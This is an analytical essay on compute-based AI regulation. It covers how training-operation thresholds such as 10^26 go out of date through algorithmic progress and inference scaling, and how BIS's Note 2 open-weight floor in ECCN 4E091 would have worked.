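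The federal FRONTIER Act would count the original training run and any later "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) notes that officials could adjust the threshold. There may also be a rival bill with a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attributed such a draft to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover much smaller companies. The article's only source is a social media post by Sacks, who opposes the draft.

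Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for classified tests to determine which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", the Congressional Research Service reports. Officials would therefore judge a model by how well it performs rather than by how much computation was used to train it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. They reason that the less precise a measure is, the less burdensome the requirements it triggers should be. A crude measure can justify requiring a notification or a round of tests, because these place relatively little burden on the developer of a harmless model. A regulator can also require some precautions until the test results are in, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

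Other regulators already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create. A large number of users is a good reason to check whether a platform is harmful, but it doesn't prove that it is.

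By this standard, Biden's order and the EU's AI Act used compute largely as Heim and Koessler recommend. ECCN 4E091 fits less well, because exceeding 10^26 operations led directly to a licence requirement and, for many destinations, a likely refusal. The entry had no exemption for models that tests had shown to be harmless. BIS argued that a single theft could not be undone, which is a good reason for precaution before a model has been tested but a weaker one afterwards.

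Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer who cuts training compute and keeps the same methods gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between compute and capability over time, but they expected this to happen gradually. They also doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model match one pre-trained with many times more compute, partly because some of those improvements work best on large models.

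Critics think the link is too unstable even for this limited purpose. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that risk does not rise steadily with training compute, and that much of a model's ability depends on how people use it after training. Epoch AI warns that a threshold may not even identify the leading models if the operations that regulators count account for less and less of a model's capability.

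The two sides partly agree. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the largest compute budgets, and Heim and Koessler also want regulators to revise their thresholds. Compute is a fairly good way to rank models from the same year, since companies with similar methods get better results by using more of it. It is a much less reliable way to mark a fixed level of ability from one year to the next, but a law uses it that way when it sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and doesn't update it.

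## Why 10^26 operations no longer marks the most capable models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. These models included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Co-founder Sam McCandlish announced this on social media, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated it the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

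In January 2025, BIS expected that models trained with 10^26 operations would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. If its licence rule had survived, it would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, at least by the company's own count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warned of the opposite problem, a threshold that captures more and more models. That worry was reasonable in mid-2024, when the leading training runs used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If those runs had kept growing fourfold a year, even the smallest would have reached about 3 × 10^26 by the end of 2026.

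Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not list the ones below the threshold. "Most" also means that the strongest models could be above it. When backslashN (2026) raised the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. These are guesses based partly on prices and hardware. The disclosure therefore shows that a model can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, but not that Anthropic's best model did.

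The figure includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on social media that backslashN reports. Leaving that training out would make the disclosure much less informative, since developers now use a large and growing amount of compute at that stage. A legal count could still be higher if, like BIS's, it included the compute used to generate synthetic data.

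Outsiders cannot check the claim, and it makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. But McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would help competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had also been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. McCandlish added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic does not know how much computation its competitors use, so other companies may still be training their best models with far more than 10^26 operations.

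Kaplan attributes recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the essay by 机器之心, reports the resulting prediction that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

### How fast a compute threshold slips

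Suppose that a certain capability takes C operations to train today, and that better methods divide this number by g every year. After t years the same capability takes C / g^t operations. It takes a tenth of the original number when g^t = 10, which gives:

t = ln 10 / ln g

If g is 3, t is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. If g is 6, t is 2.303 / 1.792, or about 1.3 years. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the threshold, so 10^25 goes out of date as fast as 10^26.

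If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train takes 10^25 after about 15 months, and a law with a 10^26 threshold no longer covers it. A developer who still uses 10^26 operations gets a model that would have taken 10^27 with the old methods, so the threshold now covers only models more capable than those it was written for.

President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold at the end of October 2023, just over three years before Anthropic's disclosure. The table shows how far the threshold would have fallen behind by then at four rates taken from published estimates.

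| Yearly factor g | Time to halve the compute needed | Time to slip tenfold | Operations needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 15 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| 9 | 3.8 months | 13 months | 1 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 3 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe. A single Nvidia A100 chip performs 3 × 10^20 operations in less than two weeks, and nobody has reported using so little compute to train a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023. A rate of sixtyfold a year may describe a short period or a particular way of measuring, but it probably did not last three years. The first two rows are more plausible, and in both, the compute needed to match a 10^26-operation model from 2023 has fallen by more than a factor of ten.

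Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show which row is right. Calculating g requires the number of operations used to train at least two models of similar capability from different dates, and Anthropic published no operation counts.

The formula also gives a rough date for a more distant problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a scenario in which governments try to stop anyone from training dangerous models by banning training above a compute threshold and monitoring every large cluster of AI chips. Algorithmic progress would undermine both measures, because it would let people train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold and on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

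An A100 chip performs about 10^22 operations in a year, so a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would have to take 10,000 times fewer before one A100 could train it in a year. Reaching that point would take about five years if the number of operations needed kept falling sixfold a year, and more than eight if it kept falling threefold. Nobody knows whether progress could continue that far, and a single chip may not have enough memory for such a model.

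### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They first needed a way to compare models from different years. Most AI benchmarks, or standard tests, are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Two models can be compared directly only if both were tested on the same benchmark.

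Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and fitted these numbers to the scores. Their formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. The resulting scale allows comparison of models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings allow comparison of players who have never met. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65.

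The next step was to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated the two in turn:

1. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168.
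2. With k fixed, they calculated b for the most capable models of each period. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. An increase in b allows a developer to use less compute for the same capability. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

With k at 0.168, going from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's through compute alone would take about 500 times as much, but better methods made this unnecessary. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year in total, so the 0.3 points from better methods were slightly more than half. The remaining 0.25 would require about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler had assumed. Algorithms play a somewhat smaller role in this estimate than in Kaplan's, but the data for this estimate end in 2025.

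The estimate's weak point is k, which measures how much models improve with more compute. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. The original LLaMA family gives a rate of fivefold a year and LLaMA 2 gives fourfold, but LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. LLaMA 3.1 has a lower k, meaning more compute improved those models less, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less than the other two but found no strong reason to leave it out. Each family has only four models, so the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress depends on how a dozen Meta models responded to scale. Including the error in each family, the plausible range is from onefold a year, which means no progress, to fiftyfold.

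The estimated rate also depends on which models count as leading. Ho and colleagues based their main estimate on the most capable models. When they instead used the models with the best methods for their size, they estimated a rate of about ninefold, with a range of three to forty. Barnett cites estimates by several researchers that run from threefold to sixtyfold.

Some of the measured progress may not come from training. Every model that advanced the frontier in the data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. These models do better partly because they use more computation for each answer, but the formula includes only training compute, so the whole gain is counted as better methods. The effect is the same for a regulator counting training operations, because a model with a given training total can do more than before, although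 the user has to pay for the extra computation.

A single value of g may also not fit training runs of every size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a new model design that saves a tenth of the compute, or a little less, at 10^20 operations but three-quarters of it at 10^25. Many real improvements also help large runs most. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this pattern. If it is common, a company near the threshold gains more from new methods than a university group does. The table above would then overstate how far the compute needed for a capability can fall, because the methods that reduce it would help less as the runs got smaller.

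AI progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of data as in the two years before. The change came in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that loss, or prediction error, across 13 OpenAI models had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years.

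Neither result is an estimate of g, because a company can lower the loss or raise the capability score by using more compute as well as by improving its methods. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis also found that growth in capability scores had not sped up by anywhere near a factor of seven. Still, both results suggest that a rate measured on models from before 2026 may be too low for the next few years. McCandlish expects the same, because AI is beginning to do some of the research on algorithms.

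### Keys and models on one scale

By the rule that computing power doubles every 18 months, an encryption key in effect loses two-thirds of a bit a year. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or about 2^86, in effect loses one bit each time the compute needed for a given capability halves. If that compute falls sixfold a year, it halves every 4.6 months, and the threshold loses 2.6 bits a year.

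At that rate, the 16 extra bits in a 56-bit key make it last 24 years longer than a 40-bit key. Sixteen halvings take just over six years at the sixfold annual rate and ten years at the threefold rate. Even at the lowest rate in the table, a compute threshold goes out of date more than twice as fast as a key length did.

A 56-bit DES key takes as many trials to find today as it did in the 1970s, and only the price of a trial has fallen. In AI, algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The closest equivalent in encryption is a shortcut for breaking a cipher, like the one found in the phone cipher GEA-1. Cryptographers treat such a discovery as a reason to abandon the cipher, while AI companies routinely pay researchers to look for similar savings.

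Cheaper chips also reduce the price of each operation. If methods improve sixfold a year and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 9.5-fold a year, halving every 3.7 months. A threshold in dollars, such as the $100 million test in California's vetoed bill, would go out of date at this combined rate, faster than a threshold in operations, which is affected only by better methods.

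This comparison makes the AI figure look more exact than it is. Anyone can calculate how many keys a 56-bit cipher allows, and the 18-month assumption was only about a month off the pace of DES searches between 1997 and 2025. But the range of one to fifty that Ho and colleagues found corresponds to anything from no halving at all to a halving every two months.

Capability is also a matter of degree, whereas an attacker either has a key or does not. Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. The benchmarks in that study lean towards mathematics and reasoning, while a regulator may care most about whether a model can help someone attack a computer network. The compute needed to reach that ability could fall more quickly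 or more slowly than the average.

A compute threshold can go out of date suddenly, for example when someone finds a new way to use existing models. Key lengths also went out of date in jumps, because volunteers could suddenly add thousands of computers to the search for a key.

### Computation spent when a model is used

A law that counts only training operations leaves out inference, the computation a model performs to answer questions. A model can use more inference by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computation on each problem.

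Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier research had found that ten times as much inference often improves a model as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, measured in powers of ten:

effective training = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

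By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the US threshold, would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 if it used 10,000 times the usual computation for each answer. The exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, and Ord rounds the result up to 10^27. With 0.5, the lowest value in the earlier research, the result is exactly 10^26, so the model would still perform like one at the threshold. With 0.7, a model trained with 10^25 operations would need only about 27 times the usual computation for each answer to match one at the threshold.

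Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research, a tool released in early 2025 that searches the web and writes reports, might already do better than a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations. Its own training compute might still be below that threshold.

The main limit Ord notes is that many inference techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't improve the answer, and researchers take considerable time to find a way past it. A model like GPT-4, given 100,000 times the usual computation, might be unable to use most of it. But the plateaus were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

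Extra inference also helps with some tasks much more than others. It helps most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and some mathematics, and with tasks that take people a long time. It helps less with questions people answer by intuition or from memory. A regulator worried about automated attacks on software therefore has more reason for concern about inference than one worried about the knowledge stored in a model.

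Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, inference costs money every time the model is used. If each answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many users. Someone who steals the weights of such a model still needs many chips to get the best out of it. Barnett makes the related point that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring.

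This protection is getting weaker. Research summarised in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A use that only a large company can afford this year may soon be affordable for a small one.

Ord wrote when the gains from larger pre-training runs seemed to be running out, and treated more inference as a possible replacement for them. The fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 suggests that pre-training has started to improve quickly again, so inference has added to those gains rather than replaced them. Either way, Ord's objection to the thresholds depends only on whether two models with the same training total can perform very differently when their users pay for different amounts of computation.

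A regulator could add inference compute to the total, but Ord points out that the law would then apply to a way of using a model rather than to the model itself. The same weights might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning. Officials would have to decide what counts as special training, and the rule would lose much of the clarity that made a numerical threshold attractive.

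Developers can also use inference during training. They let a model use a lot of computation on a problem, then train a new model to produce the same answer directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It played 25,000 games against itself while searching many moves ahead, learned to predict the moves the search chose, and then repeated the process with the improved model. Whether this computation counts toward a threshold depends on which stages of development the law includes.

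Distillation has a similar effect, as does starting from an existing model, because the developer benefits from earlier computation, perhaps done by another company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that both practices can produce a model of comparable ability with much less compute, possibly keeping it below a threshold. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, since smaller models are cheaper to run. As more strong models become available to learn from, the compute used to train any one model becomes a weaker indicator of its capability.

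### Whether compute is still worth measuring

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, concluded that a compute threshold fixed in law was short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's objection that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The same objection would apply to lowering the threshold on a schedule, which could work if thresholds only went out of date at a steady rate.

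The evidence since then mostly supports Hooker. A legislator who wanted to lower the threshold on a schedule would have to choose a rate, and published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over three years, a threefold rate would divide the threshold by 27, and a sixfold rate would divide it by 216. A schedule also could not have allowed for reasoning models, which within a few months changed what a given amount of training could achieve.

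Hooker's objection is weaker when applied to models from the same year. Within each family that Ho and colleagues examined, models trained with more compute were more capable. Nesov made a similar point about Anthropic's disclosure. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are about three times as efficient, then matching it would still take about 10^26. The compute and efficiency figures are guesses, but they illustrate how a model below the threshold can be at the frontier while the strongest model still needs more compute than the threshold.

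Heim and Koessler never expected compute to be enough by itself. They call it "misguided" to debate whether capability thresholds would be better, because regulators can use both. Their argument works for a law that uses compute only as a first filter to decide which models to test for capability, except that a frontier model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would never be tested.

Defenders of compute as a measure have a better argument when they point to what companies use outside their final training runs. Kaplan, who disclosed how little compute most Claude models had taken, also wrote that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test hundreds of ideas for better methods, most of which fail. The successful ones let the final run use fewer operations, which lowers the number that the law counts.

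Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this as a formula in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. The labour can come from people or AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, and doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster. The exponents come from another writer's model, and Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on them.

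METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute that Anthropic bought for its researchers and argues that the share is below half. If Tadepalli is right, a government that wanted to slow AI down could do more by limiting research compute than by limiting the size of a single training run.

Total compute also makes the leading developers easy to identify. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations, that quarter's spending would have paid for about 140 such runs. Much of the money must have gone to serving customers, so the total doesn't measure research spending.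 But no small company spends nearly that much, whatever the size of its largest training run.

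## The 2025 clause that tied the line to the best open-weight model

Requiring an export licence for a closed-weight model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger model for free. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted this argument in its January 2025 control on model weights, reasoning that people who wanted AI for hostile purposes would have "no incentive to divert" a closed model weaker than the best open one. BIS also expected increasingly powerful models to be available from foreign sources, so a limit fixed at 10^26 operations would eventually cover models no longer worth controlling. It therefore added a clause, Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, that could raise the limit as open-weight models improved.

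Goodman and colleagues had similarly set their lower bound on computer exports at the speed of the best machine that governments could not realistically control. Officials could work out a computer's rating from its specifications, but to apply Note 2 they would have had to work out how much computation it takes to match a model, which is much harder.

### Note 2, phrase by phrase

Under Note 2, a closed model needs no licence if its developer trained it with "fewer 'operations' than the number needed" to match the best open-weight model. That number is the open-weight floor. The wording of the note implies four steps:

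1. Find "the most advanced artificial intelligence model that has been 'published'". US export rules treat software as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A model's licence terms can therefore decide whether it counts, as the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* points out.
2. Measure how capable that model is "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Leading on a single test is not enough.
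3. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with "the most efficient 'published' methods". The open model's own training total does not settle this. If its developer wasted computation, the floor is lower than that total. If its developer kept its best methods secret, the floor may be higher.
4. Compare the result with the number of operations used to train the closed model.

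The note ends by saying that, to provide certainty, the number needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this sentence, every better published method would lower the floor. Suppose the floor was 2 × 10^26 operations and a company had trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26. If published methods became six times more efficient each year, the floor would drop below the company's total within two months, and the company would need a licence for a model it had been exporting freely.

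### The effective threshold

The entry covers closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and Note 2 exempts those below the floor. Together they give a simple formula, in which F is the open-weight floor:

effective threshold = max(10^26, F)

A closed model needs a licence only if its total training compute reaches the larger of the two numbers. F can rise when a stronger open model appears, but it never falls. BIS did not write the rule as a formula. The values of F below are unofficial calculations based on the rule's text and outside estimates.

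In January 2025 the two obvious candidates for the best open model were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company had published on 26 December. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. It also gives DeepSeek-V3 the higher score on its capability index, 133 against 129. DeepSeek had described its training methods in a technical report, so its own total is a reasonable estimate of F:

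effective threshold = max(10^26, 3.3 × 10^24) = 10^26

The clause therefore changed nothing when the rule took effect, because F would have had to grow thirtyfold to matter. Using Llama's training total would have given an F of 3.8 × 10^25, still well below the fixed limit. Epoch AI lists both models as open for "restricted use", so an exporter might have questioned whether they counted as published. Excluding them would still have left the clause without effect, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such restriction, scored about the same as Llama and took 7.8 × 10^24 operations to train.

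### Leading open-weight models of 2026

Open-weight models improved quickly after January 2025, but mostly without much more training compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates up to January 2026, then rough calculations for two later models.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% |
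| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | About 3 × 10^25, if trained on 50 trillion tokens | 30% |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | About 1.7 × 10^25, if trained on 50 trillion tokens | 17% |

Kimi K3 is by far the largest of these models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. But K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only the parameters active on each token count towards its training compute.

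*GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running K3 efficiently, gives the dimensions of a typical layer. It has 896 experts, of which 16 are active for each token, plus two shared experts that are always active. Adding up the weights gives about 29.8 billion parameters in this part of the layer, of which about 720 million are active. If the same proportion, 2.4%, held for the whole model, K3 would have about 68 billion active parameters. A larger share of parameters is active outside these layers, so 100 billion is a more cautious estimate.

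With 100 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have needed to train K3 on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The table's figure of 50 trillion tokens is a generous assumption. Even if reinforcement learning and other later training doubled the compute, K3 would still have used only about 6 × 10^25 operations.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among open-weight models as of December 2026, and Amazon Ergo first among American ones. Ergo's label in Raschka's model gallery indicates 55 billion active parameters. At that size, training would take about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Moonshot does not appear to have published a training total for K3.1 Pro. The model could have crossed 10^26 operations only if Moonshot trained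 it on a much larger scale than K3.

By the best available estimates, no leading open model of 2026 would have raised the line. One reason is that most of these models come from companies that cannot afford very large training runs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Such companies survive by getting more out of each operation, so BIS had tied the line to the part of the industry with the strongest reasons to keep training compute low.

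The main uncertainty comes from the phrase "published methods". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe, a description of what text the developer used and how it prepared that text. Someone relying only on published methods might therefore need more operations than the original developer. If K3 took 3 × 10^25, published methods would have to be more than three times less efficient than Moonshot's to bring F up to 10^26. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress, that would put Moonshot about eight months ahead of the published research. This is possible, but Moonshot would have had to leave much of its method unpublished.

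### What the no-decrease sentence freezes

The sentence about algorithmic improvements leaves open what exactly must not decrease.

It might freeze only the estimate for a particular open model. When a stronger model took the lead, officials would make a new estimate with the latest methods, and the new number could be lower. If the rule had existed in the summer of 2024, officials might have set F at Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations. After DeepSeek-V3 appeared, F would have dropped by more than 90%, entirely because of better methods, leaving exporters with very little certainty.

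The sentence makes more sense if it freezes the floor, so that F keeps the highest value it has ever had. The formula above uses this reading, which suits BIS's stated aim of certainty. *The Parting Blow*, by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, also fits this reading, describing a scale that can "float upwards" with published models. The reading also avoids a contradiction, because if matching the weaker model officially takes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, matching a stronger one cannot officially take fewer.

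A company could also argue that the sentence freezes training methods as of January 2025, so officials would have to calculate every new floor as if nobody had improved them since. That reading would make a large difference, because most of the progress in open models has come from better methods.

A rough calculation shows how large. GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores on both scales make it possible to convert Ho and colleagues' figure for the gain from extra compute to Epoch AI's index, where ten times the compute comes to about nine points. Kimi K2.5 scores 148, fifteen points above DeepSeek-V3, so matching it with DeepSeek-V3's methods would take about 50 times DeepSeek-V3's compute:

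F ≈ 50 × 3.3 × 10^24 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26

On this reading, Kimi K2.5 would have raised the effective threshold by two-thirds in January 2026, although Moonshot used only 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train it. The result is very uncertain, ranging from about 7 × 10^25 operations, which would leave the threshold unchanged, to more than 10^27, depending on which family of Meta models is used to estimate the gain from extra compute.

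Freezing the methods is hard to reconcile with the instruction to use the most efficient published ones. It would also have exempted some very strong models. A company using 2026 methods could have trained a closed model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than 25 times Kimi K2.5's total, and exported it without a licence because matching Kimi K2.5 with the frozen methods would have taken even more operations.

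### Operations instead of capability

In the introduction to the rule, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised it the same way and added that such models would be exempt even above 10^26 operations. Note 2, however, compares the number of operations used to train the closed model with the number needed to match the open one, regardless of how capable the closed model is.

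Suppose that matching the best open model takes 2 × 10^26 operations with published methods. One company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations but uses them poorly, and the model scores below the open one. The company still needs a licence, although anyone who might steal its model could download a better one. A second company has secret methods that are five times as efficient as the published ones. It trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 7.5 × 10^26 with published methods. This company needs no licence, even though its model is far stronger than the open one.

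BIS had reason to expect cases like the second. In the same rule, it explained that closed models were ahead partly because "proprietary algorithmic advances" let their developers get more capability from the same computing power. A floor based on published methods is therefore most generous to the companies with the best proprietary methods.

Real models show the same mismatch. The table applies the rule to some of them as if it had remained in force. The scores and estimates come from Epoch AI, which labels the compute figure for Grok 4 speculative.

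| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Capability score | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes |
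| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule took effect. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out the following month with slightly lower scores, but the margins of error overlap, so the three models are best treated as equals. By BIS's argument, a thief had little reason to steal either closed model. Yet both would have remained subject to the controls, because xAI and OpenAI had each used about a hundred times as many operations as DeepSeek. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of the four, which made it the closed model most worth stealing, but it was trained with well under 10^26 operations.

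Grok 4 is a similar case. When it came out, it was stronger than any open model, and a licence requirement made sense. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 matched it. A comparison of capability would then have freed Grok 4 from the requirement, but Note 2 would have done so only if officials had frozen the methods and arrived at one of the higher estimates.

Comparing models by capability would have had its own problems, because test scores are easier to manipulate than operation counts and a small revision to a score could change a model's status. Using operations also kept the two parts of the entry consistent. But operations are a weaker proxy for performance in Note 2 than in the main threshold, which separates models that differ in training compute. Note 2 is meant to determine whether one developer's model is better than another's when the two developers have used quite different methods.

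### An adjustment in one direction

The effective threshold is the larger of 10^26 and F, so it can never be lower than 10^26. Note 2 could therefore only have exempted models that the fixed limit covered, and could not have extended the rule to a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. By Anthropic's count, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been outside the rule whatever the value of F.

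The clause could raise the limit automatically, which favoured exporters, but to lower it BIS would have had to issue a new rule, as with any other entry on the control list. BIS thought that models below 10^26 operations were already too widespread to control, which was fair for the models of the time. But algorithmic progress allows developers to train stronger models below the same limit, and those models are not widespread until someone publishes or steals their weights.

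The clause was weak even as a way to keep the line from covering too much. As published methods improve, open developers can release stronger models without using more operations, so F can stay the same. From December 2024 to January 2026, the score of the leading open models rose by fifteen points, about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the number of operations used to train them less than doubled.

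Publishing a very large model would not necessarily have raised F either. If xAI had released the weights of Grok 3 in early 2025, the best open model would still have been about as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, so F would have stayed near that number. Grok 3 would have become exempt as a published model, but closed models of the same size and capability would not have.

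### Models built on open ones

The companion rule in Note 1 covers private models built on open ones. It allows extra training without a licence up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher.

That phrase has two possible meanings, because the entry contains two notes numbered 2. One is the note on the open-weight floor. The other is a technical note that defines "operations", and on that reading the 25% would be a share of a model's training total. The first reading produces a neater result. Since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26, the allowance for extra training is always a quarter of the effective threshold:

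allowance = max(2.5 × 10^25, F/4) = max(10^26, F) / 4

The allowance stays at 2.5 × 10^25 while F is below 10^26, as it probably was throughout 2025 and 2026. If a new open model raised F to 2 × 10^26, the allowance would double to 5 × 10^25.

Published accounts of the rule disagree about the figures:

| Source | Fixed allowance | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Control list entry | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
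| Introduction to the same rule | 2 × 10^25 | 25% |
| ArentFox Schiff | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| WilmerHale | 10^25 | 10% |

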